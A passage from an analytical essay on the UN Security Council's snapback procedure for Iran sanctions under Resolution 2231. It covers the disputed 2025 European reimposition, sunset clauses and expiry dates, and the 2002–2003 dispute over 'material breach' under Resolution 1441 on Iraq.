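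American sanctions still had force. The Treasury threatened anyone who violated the restored measures, and European firms faced both American penalties and an EU law, the blocking statute, that forbids them to comply with some American sanctions on Iran. But the United States had been applying that pressure under its own law since 2018. The notification added a claim of UN authority that hardly anyone accepted, and the arms embargo lapsed on schedule in October.

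Collective refusal is a crude way to test whether a notification is valid, because a violator's friends can just as easily refuse to recognise a valid one. The refusal in 2020 was persuasive because close American allies took part in it. They agreed with the United States that Iran was in breach and that the end of the embargo was dangerous, so it was hard to accuse them of shielding Iran.

### Writing the missing rule

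Craft herself identified the simplest fix when she observed that the Council could have written "currently". That word would have defeated her argument, but a clause using it would also need a rule for when a state stops participating. The clause could provide that a state loses the right to trigger snapback on the day it gives written notice of withdrawal or announces in any official form that it is ending its participation.

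A state that stays in the agreement but stops carrying out its commitments is harder to deal with. If Trump had restored American sanctions in 2018 without announcing an exit, and had kept sending a diplomat to the Joint Commission, the E3 would have lost their best argument. Craft's other suggested wording, a requirement of full performance, would cover that case, but it would also give the accused state a defence every time, since most governments have carried out some commitment late or in part. A narrower test might take away the right to trigger snapback only from a state that has openly stopped performing a listed core commitment, such as the sanctions relief it promised.

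The text would also have to name a person or panel outside the Council to apply the test, because a Council resolution could be vetoed, and set a deadline well inside the 30 days. It should also say what happens if no ruling arrives. In 2020 Washington assumed that a notification counts until somebody overrules it, while Guterres acted as if it has no effect until somebody confirms it. Under the first rule, a government with a bad claim can restore sanctions for a time. Under the second, a violator's allies can block a good claim by withholding their agreement, which is the power the reverse veto was meant to take from them.

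## The European reimposition of 2025 and its disputed effect

When France, Germany and the United Kingdom turned to snapback in 2025, none of them had left the JCPOA or announced that it would, so they did not face the problem that had defeated the United States' attempt. They were short of time, though, because the right to start the procedure would lapse on 18 October.

### An offer with a deadline

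In July 2025, a few weeks after Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, the E3 offered to extend that date once. According to a later statement by the three governments, published by the German Foreign Office, Iran had to resume direct, unconditional negotiations with the United States, meet its inspection obligations again and deal with its stock of highly enriched uranium. In *Iran nuclear* (2025), a letter of 8 August to Guterres, the E3 foreign ministers wrote that Iran had not answered and that they were prepared to start snapback unless Iran reached a diplomatic solution or accepted the extension by the end of August.

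Iran had already promised to accept inspections and limit its uranium, but it had never promised to negotiate with the United States, which had left the deal in 2018 and had just attacked Iranian territory. The E3 were therefore using the old sanctions partly to obtain something the JCPOA did not require, which made it easier for Iran to accuse them of bad faith.

Russia and China proposed extending the JCPOA and Resolution 2231 without placing conditions on Iran. According to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025), their first draft, which Russia circulated on 24 August, would have prolonged both until 18 April 2026 and suspended any substantive discussion of them in the Council until then. Several members, including the Europeans and the United States, objected that this would keep the E3 from starting snapback. Russia and China dropped the suspension from their 28 August draft but added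 no conditions.

The E3 notified the Council the same day, so that the 30 days would end before Russia took over the Council's presidency in October. Their notification, *Lettre datée du 28 août 2025* (2025), sets out seven grounds. By May 2025 Iran held 408.6 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, more than nine times the amount at which the IAEA no longer rules out a bomb. It was enriching uranium at Fordow, which the JCPOA prohibited. It had also exceeded the limits on heavy water and centrifuge research, and stopped the IAEA's extra inspections under the deal.

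For four of the seven grounds, the letter cites an IAEA finding from November 2019 alongside one from May 2025. The E3 had filed a formal complaint about Iran in January 2020, so they presumably paired the findings to present one continuous breach, already in dispute for five years. The other three grounds, which all concern inspections and monitoring, rest on the 2025 report alone.

The ministers also wrote that each of them was acting "individually in our national capacity". Resolution 2231 does not say what happens if states that notify jointly later disagree, and this wording partly fills that gap. The letter seems to have contained three notifications, so France could not have stopped the procedure while Germany and Britain remained dissatisfied.

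The letter omits Resolution 1835 from its list of resolutions that would return, probably by mistake. The omission made no difference, because paragraph 12 of Resolution 2231 determines which resolutions return and lists all six.

### Two votes in September

South Korea held the Council presidency in September and, unlike Indonesia and Niger in 2020, tabled the draft that paragraph 11 requires. The Council voted on 19 September, and Mishra reports the split in *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*.

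| Vote on keeping the sanctions lifted | Members |
|---|---|
| In favour (4) | Algeria, China, Pakistan, Russia |
| Against (9) | Denmark, France, Greece, Panama, Sierra Leone, Slovenia, Somalia, United Kingdom, United States |
| Abstaining (2) | Guyana, South Korea |

The draft fell five votes short, so Britain, France and the United States did not need their vetoes to defeat it. The reverse veto still mattered because it meant that sanctions would return if the draft failed. Nine members opposed sanctions relief, exactly the number of votes needed to pass an ordinary sanctions resolution, but Russia or China would have vetoed such a resolution.

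Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, began the meeting with a point of order, saying there were no legal, political or procedural grounds for holding the vote. He then voted for the draft. China's ambassador warned against rushing and also voted for it. Russia can say that it voted under protest, but taking part made it harder to argue that no procedure had started. Opponents of the American attempt in 2020 did not face this problem because nobody submitted a draft.

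A week later, on 26 September, the Council also rejected the Russian and Chinese draft for a six-month extension. According to Sedehi, Iranian foreign minister Abbas Araghchi told the meeting that he had reached an agreement with his French counterpart two days earlier and that the Europeans had dropped it under American pressure.

The 30-day period ended at midnight GMT (8 p.m. on 27 September in New York), and according to the E3, the six earlier resolutions applied again.

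### What came back

Besides the arms embargo and the missile bans, snapback restored a ban on transferring nuclear technology, asset freezes on listed people and organisations, rules for inspecting suspect Iranian ships and aircraft, and calls for vigilance in financial dealings with Iran (Dolzikova 2025, *Snapback*, RUSI). The restored demand to suspend enrichment also covers reprocessing and heavy-water work. Snapback did more than enforce the JCPOA's limits, because the deal had let Iran enrich uranium to a low level and the old resolutions do not let it enrich at all.

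UN sanctions bind governments, but European banks and shipping firms must follow European or British law. The EU and Britain therefore had to restore their own sanctions, and did so within days. The EU went well beyond the UN list, renewing its ban on importing Iranian crude oil and freezing the assets of Iran's central bank. EU foreign policy rules required all 27 member governments to agree to the EU measures, so these did not return by default.

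### Had the E3 finished the dispute steps?

The foreign ministers of Iran, Russia and China wrote jointly that the Council should treat the notification as "null and void", Iran International reported. Their most detailed argument is about the dispute steps in paragraph 36 of the JCPOA. In its *Letter dated 29 August 2025* (2025), the Russian Foreign Ministry argues that the E3 had to complete those steps before going to the Council. It says the Joint Commission never met to consider the European complaint of 14 January 2020, and that Russia said publicly that month that the mechanism had not started.

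Sedehi also writes that the Commission never convened, but the evidence in the E3's notification suggests that it did. Borrell, the Commission's coordinator, confirmed the E3's referral to the dispute mechanism on the day it was made. According to the E3, the participants then agreed to take more time. The Commission met on 26 February 2020 and recorded serious concerns about Iran's nuclear commitments. Its chair described the meeting as a follow-up to Borrell's statement of 24 January. The Commission met three more times that year, the last time at ministerial level. Russia can deny that these meetings were part of the dispute procedure, but it is hard to see what other purpose the February meeting had.

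It is less clear that the procedure ever finished. Security Council Report says the E3 suspended it. No Advisory Board gave an opinion, but this broke no rule, because under paragraph 36 the board sits only if one side asks for it. The talks of 2021 and 2022, which the E3 count among their efforts, were about Iran's breaches but also about bringing the United States back into the deal. The complaint then stayed open for three more years while Iran's programme grew far beyond what the E3 had complained about.

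The E3 could have avoided most of this argument by filing a new complaint on 24 July 2025. Under the 35-day limit, that process would have ended by 28 August, the day they notified the Council. They may have feared that filing again would look like admitting the old complaint had lapsed.

The E3's position is also awkward because they had used the same argument against Iran. When Iran began exceeding the JCPOA's limits in 2019, it said it was responding to the American withdrawal, and the E3 answered that Iran had not exhausted the dispute steps. Araghchi disputes this in a letter of 27 August 2025, which appears in *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (Iran's Permanent Mission to the IAEA, 2025), saying that Iran invoked the mechanism first, in May 2018.

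| | Iran's complaint | The E3's complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 10 May 2018 | 14 January 2020 |
| Subject | American withdrawal and Europe's failure to make up for it | Iran's breaches of its nuclear limits |
| Meetings the complainant relies on | 25 May 2018 (senior officials) and 6 July 2018 (foreign ministers) | 26 February, 1 September, 16 December and 21 December 2020, the last of ministers |
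| Recognition by the coordinator | None, according to the E3 | On the same day |
| Who denies that it counted | The E3 and the EU | Iran, Russia and China |
| What the complainant did next | Exceeded the limits from 2019 | Notified the Council in August 2025 |

Each side counts its own meetings and dismisses the other's. The coordinator's recognition strengthens the E3's case, but the coordinator is the EU's foreign policy chief, whom Iran does not regard as neutral. The JCPOA also does not require anyone to recognise a complaint for it to be valid.

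On 19 September, Britain's ambassador, Barbara Woodward, took the plain reading of paragraph 11 and told the Council that a participant's notification was enough. This would explain how the E3 could require Iran to follow the dispute steps but skip them themselves, since Iran was acting under the deal and the E3 were acting under the resolution. It makes the bargain a strange one, though, because a state must go through the dispute steps before it suspends some of its own promises but may restore every UN sanction without them. The bargain also differs from what Churkin described when Russia voted for the resolution in 2015.

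For the objection to succeed, Iran, Russia and China must show both that paragraph 11 depends on the dispute steps and that the 2020 complaint did not satisfy those steps. They have a fair case on each point, but the E3 need to be right about only one, and the resolution's wording favours the E3 on whether the steps were required at all.

### Good faith and the E3's own breaches

The Iranian Foreign Ministry (2025) called it bad faith to use snapback just after a former participant in the deal had badly damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, arguing that this rewarded the state that broke the agreement and punished its victim. Araghchi also complained that the E3 went ahead even though Iran and the IAEA had reached an agreement in Cairo on 9 September, after the notification, on procedures for resuming inspections.

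The texts offer little support for Iran's position. The E3's letter gives the account of good-faith efforts specified in paragraph 37 of the JCPOA, citing two proposals that Iran rejected in 2022 and seven rounds of meetings in the year before the notification. The Cairo arrangement addressed only part of one of the E3's three conditions, so they had reason to be dissatisfied. But even if Iran had met all three, only the notifying states could have called off the procedure.

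The E3's claim to have "continuously complied" with their own commitments is weaker. The JCPOA required the EU and Britain to lift further sanctions on 18 October 2023, known as Transition Day, but they kept those sanctions in place. They also imposed new ones on Iranian airlines and shipping companies. In their defence, the E3 cite INSTEX, a channel they set up to support trade with Iran despite American sanctions. Araghchi calls it symbolic because it never handled much business.

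The best defence of the E3's conduct in 2023 is that Iran broke the deal first, and that paragraph 36 of the JCPOA lets a complainant withhold its own performance when a dispute remains unresolved. So even if the E3 could invoke paragraph 11 of Resolution 2231 without first going through the dispute process, their claim to have kept the deal still depends on their 2020 complaint.

Breaking some of their commitments did not necessarily end the E3's right to start snapback. Araghchi argued in July 2025 that "flagrant violations" had ended the E3's status as participants. In joint letters, Iran, Russia and China used the 2020 argument about lost rights against the E3, quoting the International Court's Namibia opinion. Sedehi points out that the court has repeatedly declined to dismiss claims at the outset because of the claimant's own misconduct, and suggests that Iran, Russia and China would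 have a better argument based on reciprocity and good faith. Under paragraph 11, the right depends on whether a state is a participant, and the E3, unlike the United States in 2020, had neither announced an exit nor stopped taking part. If breaking some commitments ended a state's participation, Iran's would have ended in 2019, possibly leaving only Russia and China in the deal.

Russia and China also argue that Resolution 2231 expired on schedule in October 2025, ending the sanctions for good. This argument adds nothing to the other objections. The E3's *Letter dated 20 November 2025* (2025) explains that the paragraph setting the expiry date ended three weeks before that date, when the procedure was completed. If the notification was invalid, the sanctions never returned, so the expiry date does not affect whether they apply.

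### A committee that needs everyone's consent

Guterres declined to act in 2020, but in 2025 his staff informed all UN members that the sanctions applied again and put the old sanctions lists back online. Russia demanded that the UN remove the announcement, arguing that the Secretariat must not take sides when the Council is divided. The Secretariat probably found it easier to act this time because the Council had held the vote that paragraph 11 prescribes, and most members accepted the result.

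The sanctions also depend on the 1737 Committee, which consists of all fifteen Council members. It adds names to the list, considers exemptions and looks into violations. It decides by consensus. The chair circulates a proposal, which passes if nobody objects within ten days, and all members must agree even on a meeting's agenda. Sedehi points out that Russia and China can therefore block everything the Committee does by objecting, without casting a veto.

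The Council could not agree who should chair its committees in 2026 because Russia and China deny that the Iran sanctions committee exists, and the dispute left the other sanctions committees waiting for chairs too. In March the United States, which held the Council presidency, took over the chair's functions and drafted a report on the Committee's first six months. Russia and China objected, and the report went no further, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026). In April they opposed an American request to update the sanctions list and rejected the Secretariat's candidates for the Panel of Experts. Diplomats told The National that there were eight candidates. By September the Committee had not met in the year since the E3 and their allies considered it restored, Arab News reported.

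The panel's status was doubtful because snapback restored Resolution 1929, which had created it for an initial year, but not the later renewal. The E3 and the United States seem to have treated that year as starting again, so that the mandate would end on 27 September 2026. Ten days earlier, Russia and China vetoed the American draft to extend the mandate, though eleven Council members supported the draft. The UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Despite these vetoes of the Panel of Experts' mandate* accepts that the panel "will no longer operate" but maintains that the sanctions still bind every state. JNS's *Waltz blasts Russia, China for killing Iran snapback sanctions panel* reports that Waltz did not explain how the panel that Washington wants to set up outside the Council would work.

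Council members also disagree about whether they may still discuss Iran's nuclear programme. Resolution 2231 provided that in October 2025 the Council would end its consideration of the programme and remove the item "Non-Proliferation" from its list of open matters. Russia and China say this happened. According to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025), Slovenia, which held the presidency in December 2025, left the usual half-yearly meeting off its schedule because members were so divided, and the Council met on 23 December only after eight members requested or supported a meeting. On 12 March 2026 Russia forced a vote on the agenda, and the Council adopted it by eleven votes to two, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining.

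Permanent members cannot veto procedural votes like these, so the majority can keep the item under discussion as long as it has nine votes. That majority has grown since September 2025, when nine members opposed sanctions relief. Eleven voted for the agenda in March 2026 and eleven for the panel that September, although Somalia, one of the original nine, abstained both times.

### Who applies the sanctions

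The Committee has published no report, so there is no official record of which governments carry out the measures. The American draft report from March mentions nine requests for exemptions from the asset freeze, none of which the Committee opposed. These requests are indirect evidence that the freeze is having an effect in at least a few places, because nobody needs an exemption unless a bank or government is freezing the money. Russia and China answered each request by saying that they did not consider themselves bound.

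Washington accuses Russia of trading arms with Iran, which the restored embargo prohibits. According to The National, Waltz told the General Assembly in October 2026 that Russia had transferred fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles to Iran in late 2025, and that Iran had exported arms to Russia, Venezuela and countries in Africa. These are claims by a government that was at war with Iran for part of that year, and Waltz offered them as examples of what the missing panel should investigate.

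Dolzikova expected other governments to follow the Russian and Chinese example, including some that have long helped Iran trade despite sanctions. She also expected the UN sanctions to have a limited economic effect in any case, because most of the pressure on Iran comes from American sanctions, which had deterred banks and companies since 2018. Trade figures for 2026 cannot show whether she was right, because a war and a blockade would hide any fall in Iranian trade that UN sanctions caused. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, and the United States blockaded Iranian ports. Washington and Tehran signed a memorandum in June that paused the fighting, but it expired on 17 August without a nuclear deal. In November Iran was still calling on Washington to lift the blockade, according to Tehran Times' *Iran calls on US to end aggression,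 lift maritime blockade*.

### What Iran did

Before the sanctions returned, senior Iranians had repeatedly threatened to leave the NPT, and parliament had a withdrawal bill ready. Iran did not carry out the threat in the months that followed, and the IAEA's June 2026 report still counted it as a member.

The Cairo arrangement for inspections lasted ten weeks. It survived the return of the sanctions in September, but Iran did not supply the special report it owed the IAEA on the bombed sites and the nuclear material in them. On 20 November 2025 the agency's board called on Iran to account for its uranium without delay. The board also told the agency to report on Iran's compliance with all relevant Council resolutions, including the restored ones. Iran withdrew from the arrangement that same day. Iran had already restricted inspections after the bombing in June, so snapback did not end them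 by itself. But the board could now also demand compliance with the restored resolutions, which gave Iran a new reason to refuse.

In a letter of 2 December 2026, Iran's deputy ambassador, Gholamhossein Darzi, rejected Secretary-General Guterres's latest report on Resolution 2231, according to Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.'s report on expired resolution 2231*. Darzi wrote that the resolution and every mandate under it had ended in October 2025, so neither Guterres nor the IAEA's director general had authority to report on it, and the Council had no basis for meeting to discuss their reports. The E3 maintain that snapback ended only the paragraphs that lifted the sanctions and the related paragraphs, and that the duty to report continues.

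## Enforcement rights that expire

The date Darzi relied on, 18 October 2025, was one of several that had been in Resolution 2231 from the start. Sunset clauses can end a limit on the target, a sanction against it, or the right to punish it for breaking a limit. The Iranian arrangements had all three kinds of clause, with different expiry dates.

The UN's dates were counted from Adoption Day, 18 October 2015, when the deal came into effect. The nuclear limits ran from January 2016, when the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken its first steps, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) at a Glance*.

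| Date | What was due to end | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| October 2020, after 5 years | UN restrictions on trade in major conventional arms, and a travel ban | Sanctions |
| October 2023, after 8 years | UN controls on missile-related trade, and an asset freeze | Sanctions |
| The same date | The Council's call on Iran not to work on missiles designed to carry nuclear weapons | Limit, though not a binding one |
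| October 2025, after 10 years | UN control of nuclear-related trade | Sanction |
| The same date | The rest of the resolution, including snapback | Right to punish |
| January 2026, after 10 years | The cap of 5,060 centrifuges at Iran's main enrichment plant | Limit |
| January 2031, after 15 years | The cap on enrichment at 3.67 percent | Limit |

The cap on enrichment was due to last more than five years longer than the snapback right. If Iran had kept the deal until 2025 and then enriched to 60 percent, it would have been in breach, but the Council would have needed an ordinary sanctions resolution to respond, and Russia or China could have vetoed it. Extending the snapback right until the last limit ended would have closed this gap, but it would also have kept Iran on the Council's agenda until 2031, and getting off that agenda was a large part of what Iran wanted.

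### Paragraphs 8 and 9

Under paragraph 8, all the provisions of Resolution 2231 expire ten years after Adoption Day. On that date, the old sanctions resolutions can also no longer apply, and the Council ends its consideration of Iran's nuclear programme. Under paragraph 9, neither this expiry nor the earlier ones take place if the old provisions "have been applied" through snapback.

The sanctions must already have returned by the expiry date, so a notification alone does not stop the expiry. Because the countdown takes 30 days, the E3 had to notify the Council by about 17 September 2025. If they first had to complete a fresh 35-day dispute procedure, as Russia's argument implied, they had to start it by mid-August. Iran could have committed a new breach in the final month before expiry without any risk of snapback.

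A completed snapback also changes who benefits from delay. The sanctions in the six old resolutions have no end date, so lifting those sanctions takes a new resolution, which France, Britain or the United States can veto. The E3 therefore had to choose between UN sanctions with no expiry and no prospect of UN sanctions, unless the snapback deadline was extended.

### Using the right or losing it

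For most of the ten years, the E3 had little reason to hurry. They complained in January 2020, suspended the process, and could threaten to resume it at any time. The threat was weak because Iran could expect them to wait another year. In 2025 they could no longer wait, because their right to act was about to expire. Kelsey Davenport told Just Security that once it expired, new pressure from the Council would be unlikely unless Iran clearly moved to build a weapon, because Russia and China had not even condemned Iran's breaches of its inspection obligations.

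An invented example shows how a deadline changes the calculation. Suppose an enforcer values restored sanctions at 40 points and expects to lose 25 to retaliation, so using the right is worth 15. A settlement would be worth 50, and there is a 30 percent chance of one in the next six months. The target has shut out inspectors, and the enforcer loses 12 points over six months without them because nuclear material may disappear. In either kind of extension, the enforcer uses the right at the end if the talks fail.

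| Choice | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Use the right now | 40 − 25 | 15 |
| Let it lapse and keep talking | 0.3 × 50 − 12 | 3 |
| Extend it without conditions | 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 15 − 12 | 13.5 |
| Extend it in return for inspections | 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 15 | 25.5 |

Several years before the deadline, waiting is worth 13.5 or 25.5, depending on whether inspectors have access, because the enforcer will still have the right six months later. At the deadline, waiting is worth only 3. An enforcer could therefore reasonably hold back for five years and then act in the last month without having changed its view of the target. The figure of 3 is probably too high, since the target has less reason to settle once the right has expired.

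An extension in return for inspections is easily the best result here. An unconditional extension is slightly worse than using the right if the chance of a settlement is 30 percent, but slightly better if the chance is 35 percent. Governments that disagreed only about the prospects for talks could therefore vote differently on an unconditional extension.

### The failed extension

The E3 could offer Iran more time, but only a Council resolution could change the expiry date, and Russia, China or the United States could veto one. The second annex of Resolution 2231 also allowed the Joint Commission to recommend new durations for the UN restrictions, but only by consensus of its members, who included Iran.

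Iran refused to offer anything in exchange for an extension. In a letter of 27 August 2025, published by Iran's mission to the UN (2025), Araghchi wrote that the resolution must expire on its own timetable and that any other course would set a bad precedent. He accused the E3 of using snapback to extract concessions. A letter of January 2020, which he attached, had already accused European leaders of bad faith for calling for a longer-term framework even though the deal's dates were settled.

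Iran also had a practical reason to refuse, since meeting the E3's three conditions would have gained it only six more months under the same threat. Under Davenport's version of an extension, the United States would also refrain from military action for the six months, and the interim arrangement could recognise Iran's right to a peaceful nuclear programme. The E3 could not promise American restraint themselves.

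The E3 notified the Council on 28 August, replacing the October deadline with one three weeks earlier. They kept their offer open during the countdown, as they said the next day (Germany's mission to the UN, *Stakeout of the E3 ahead of the UN Security Council Closed Consultations*, 2025). Iran then made a small concession by agreeing to the Cairo arrangement on inspections.

Russia and China wanted to extend Resolution 2231 without conditions. The final text of their draft, reproduced in Jewish Virtual Library's *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231* (2025), dropped an earlier provision that barred the Council from discussing Iran. Its three operative paragraphs would have moved the expiry to 18 April 2026 "with a possibility for a further extension", encouraged Iran and the IAEA to keep working together, and urged "all initial participants" to resume negotiations,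 a phrase that included the United States without calling it a current participant.

The draft's only binding provision was a new end date for the ten-year term. It did not mention the E3's notification, although the countdown had two days left. Council members treated the vote as a choice about whether sanctions would return, but a lawyer could have argued that they would return on 28 September even if the draft was adopted.

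The draft failed on 26 September by nine votes to four with two abstentions, and every member voted as it had a week earlier. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2025) summarises the speeches. France said that Iran had not agreed to concrete steps on inspections or on the location of 450 kilograms of enriched uranium, and had proposed "intermediate options" instead of talks with Washington. Slovenia wanted precise conditions, and Sierra Leone wanted steps with dates. Russia replied that Iran had made serious progress on the E3's conditions and that the draft contained virtually everything the West had asked for. The draft did cover most of those subjects, but it encouraged action on them rather than requiring it.

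Araghchi, who had rejected any extension a month earlier, called this one a genuine effort to keep diplomacy open. He seems to have objected mainly to the conditions attached to an extension, at least once sanctions were two days away.

### Why negotiators accept expiry dates

Iran would probably not have signed without the expiry dates. It wanted other governments to treat it as a normal member of the NPT, and the JCPOA's preamble promised this once Iran had fully carried out the deal. In the preface, Iran described the limits as a stage towards a commercial nuclear programme. Britain's ambassador, Matthew Rycroft, repeated the promise of equal treatment when the Council adopted the resolution, according to the United Nations summary.

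Dates also help governments that cannot count on their own legislatures. Under *Annex V*, the deal's implementation plan as published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), the American president would begin by waiving sanctions laws, which he could do alone. He did not have to ask Congress to repeal them until Transition Day, eight years after adoption. On the same day, Iran's government was to ask its parliament to ratify the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA wider inspection powers. The timetable postponed both votes until each side had years of performance to point to, but it also left the hardest steps to governments that had not negotiated the deal.

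Limits can also become obsolete. A cap on the number of old centrifuges restricts less as better ones arrive. A cap on the compute used to train an AI system would become obsolete faster, because developers keep training more capable systems with the same amount. An expiry date forces the parties to renegotiate or let the limit lapse, but the target may prefer to let it lapse.

Critics of the Iran deal made the expiry of its limits one of their main objections in 2015. Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, told the US Congress that March that Iran could get the bomb by complying with the deal and waiting about a decade. President Obama conceded in an interview that by years 13 to 15 Iran might need almost no time to make enough material for a weapon. The deal's defenders answered that some obligations had no end date, including Iran's pledge never to seek a nuclear weapon, and that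 inspections would continue. Under the annex, commitments with longer terms continue after Termination Day.

The critics were right that Iran would have benefited from waiting for the limits to expire, but it did not wait after the American withdrawal. It began exceeding the limits in 2019, more than six years before the first of the caps in the table was due to end, so the fear about the limits expiring was never tested. The expiry of the right to reimpose sanctions attracted less attention but turned out to matter more.

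### Keeping sanctions past their date

Two years earlier, Europe had already kept some sanctions on Iran from expiring. The UK Government's *E3 statement ahead of Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action Transition Day* (2023), dated 14 September, said the E3 would keep their nuclear-related measures and their arms and missile embargoes on Iran after Transition Day. EU governments followed on 17 October, the day before the measures were due to end. Their statement, reproduced by IEU Monitoring (2023), cited Iran's breaches since 2019 as a valid reason. They also had to adopt new legal acts to keep EU sanctions on people and companies that the UN had originally listed.

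This was much easier than snapback, since no Russian or Chinese vote was involved, but it bound only Europeans. The UN restrictions on missile trade ended on schedule for everyone else. Davenport expected the return of UN sanctions to make Iran's supply of drones to Russia illegal, which European law could not do.

Iran's foreign ministry called Europe's decision to retain the missile sanctions a "blatant violation" and an act of bad faith, according to IRNA's *Iran slams EU decision to retain missile sanctions as 'illegal'* (2023). In 2025 Iran argued that the E3 had lost the right to snapback, partly because Europe had retained these sanctions. The decision is unlikely to have encouraged Iran to believe that a later expiry date, after an extension, would be final.

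### Other ways to end a right

Drafters could have made the snapback right continue unless a vote ended it. The mandate of the Panel of Experts instead lapsed unless the Council renewed it, so vetoes could end it in September 2026. Britain's ambassador compared this with Russia's 2024 veto of the panel on North Korea, which ended 14 years of monitoring, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026). If the snapback right continued by default and the veto still applied, the United States could preserve the right forever, which Iran and Russia would be unlikely to accept. A possible compromise is to let any nine members end the right, with no veto. Such a vote would almost certainly have failed in September 2025, when only four members voted to extend sanctions relief.

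Expiry can also depend on a verified condition. Resolution 2231 used the IAEA's "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in a country remains in peaceful activities, which also requires that there be no sign of undeclared material. Most of the UN restrictions were to end on their fixed date or when the IAEA reached this conclusion, "whichever is earlier". The restrictions could therefore end early if Iran behaved well, but they would still end on the fixed date if it did not. The snapback right itself had only a fixed date. Writing "later" would have removed Iran's gain from waiting, but it would also have left Iran with no guaranteed end and put heavy political pressure on the inspectors whose conclusion would determine when the restrictions ended.

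A third possibility is to pause the expiry period while a dispute is open. If the E3's complaint of January 2020 had done this, their right would still have had about five years and nine months to run whenever the dispute ended, and the approaching expiry would not have given them a reason to act in August 2025. But a complainant could then keep the right indefinitely by never settling, so the clause would need to limit the length of the pause or have someone other than the complainant decide whether the complaint was serious enough to justify one.

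## Who decides that a breach has occurred: Resolution 1441 and Iraq

Unlike the right to restore sanctions on Iran, the Security Council's 1990 authorisation to use force against Iraq had no end date. In March 2003 the United States and Britain claimed that Iraq's breaches had revived it. According to a British government statement in Hansard (2005), the record of Parliament, no Council member had disputed that Iraq was in breach. The members disagreed about who could declare the breach serious enough to end the ceasefire, and about whether the Council had already done so.

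### Material breach

The dispute centred on "material breach", a term from treaty law. Article 60 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines it as either a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not permit, or a violation of a provision "essential to the accomplishment" of the treaty's purpose. Read literally, the second test depends on how important the provision is, not on how badly a state has violated it.

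If one of two parties commits a material breach, the other may suspend or end the treaty. If there are more than two parties, the others may do so by unanimous agreement, and in some cases a single party may suspend the treaty for itself. Article 60 does not specify who decides whether a breach is material, and its only penalty is that the others may stop performing. It also leaves intact a treaty's own provisions on breach, so drafters can write a stronger penalty and choose who decides.

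The Council began using the term about Iraq in 1991. According to *Advice on the Legal Basis for Military Action*, part of the 2016 report of Britain's Iraq Inquiry under John Chilcot, Resolution 707 condemned Iraq's failure to cooperate with weapons inspectors as a material breach of the ceasefire terms. Those terms were in a Council resolution, not a treaty, so Article 60 applied only by analogy.

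### The revival argument

The fullest official version of the argument for war comes from Goldsmith (2005), in *Full text*, the secret advice that Britain's attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, gave the prime minister, Tony Blair, on 7 March 2003. The Guardian published it two years later. The argument has three steps:

1. In November 1990, in Resolution 678, the Council authorised states to use "all necessary means" to drive Iraq out of Kuwait and to restore peace and security in the area.
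2. In April 1991, in Resolution 687, the Council set the terms of a ceasefire, which included the elimination of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. The ceasefire suspended the authority to use force but did not end it, and no later resolution ended it either.
3. If Iraq breaks the terms seriously enough to undermine the ceasefire, the suspension falls away and states may use force again under Resolution 678.

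Iraq had left Kuwait in 1991, so by 2003 the argument depended on the phrase about restoring peace and security in the area. Goldsmith admitted that few academic lawyers accepted the argument. But governments had relied on it for strikes on Iraq in January 1993 and for the American and British bombing of December 1998, and the UN's legal counsel had supported it in 1992.

The three steps leave out who decides whether a breach is serious enough. Britain held that only the Council could decide this, because the Council had set the terms. The United States held that a breach was a matter of objective fact, which any UN member could assess for itself. Goldsmith knew of no other state that took the American view.

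### What the Council wrote

Iraq had kept inspectors out since December 1998. The UN Security Council sent them back with wider powers in *Resolution 1441*, adopted on 8 November 2002. Six of the resolution's paragraphs became the basis for the later dispute.

| Paragraph | What it provides | What it contributed to the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Iraq "has been and remains in material breach" | The Council's own finding of breach, which the British version of the revival argument needed |
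| 2 | Iraq gets "a final opportunity to comply" under stricter inspections | A pause in the effect of paragraph 1 |
| 4 | False statements or omissions in Iraq's weapons declaration and failure to cooperate fully "shall constitute a further material breach", which goes to the Council "for assessment" | An advance definition of the next breach, with something still left to assess |
| 11 | The chief inspectors must immediately report any interference or failure to comply | One way to start the procedure |
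| 12 | The Council will meet at once after a report "to consider the situation" | A duty to meet, but no stated duty to decide |
| 13 | The Council recalls having warned Iraq of "serious consequences" | A penalty that the Council did not describe |

Resolution 1441 describes the trigger in some detail, though the word "and" in paragraph 4 left room to argue that Iraq had to both lie in its declaration and fail to cooperate. The resolution does not specify who decides whether a breach has occurred, or by when. Paragraph 4 also does not identify who may report a breach. The American ambassador, John Negroponte, thought any UN member could, while his Russian and Chinese counterparts mentioned only the inspectors.

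The Council accepted the gaps to reach agreement. France and Russia had objected that the first American and British draft set too low a threshold for war and gave the Council too small a role, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolution 1441*.

### Fifteen votes for different bargains

All fifteen members of the Security Council voted for Resolution 1441. Each of the five permanent members then told the Council that the resolution contained no automaticity (UN Security Council, *4644th meeting*, 2002), but they meant different things by the term.

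Negroponte said the resolution had no "hidden triggers", and that if there was a further breach, the matter would return to the Council "for discussions". He added that if the Council failed to act decisively, the resolution "does not constrain any Member State" from enforcing earlier resolutions. The British ambassador, Jeremy Greenstock, also promised a discussion. He said that if Iraq chose defiance, Britain would ensure that it was disarmed, and he trusted that other Council members would take part.

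The French ambassador, Jean-David Levitte, described a two-stage process controlled by the Council throughout. The Council would judge how serious a violation was and "draw the appropriate conclusions". He welcomed the disappearance of "all ambiguity" on this point. China's ambassador said that the Council would consider the inspectors' report "and take a position". Russia's ambassador, Sergei Lavrov, who would object to snapback in 2015 as foreign minister, conceded that the wording was not ideal and warned against "the temptation of unilateral interpretation".

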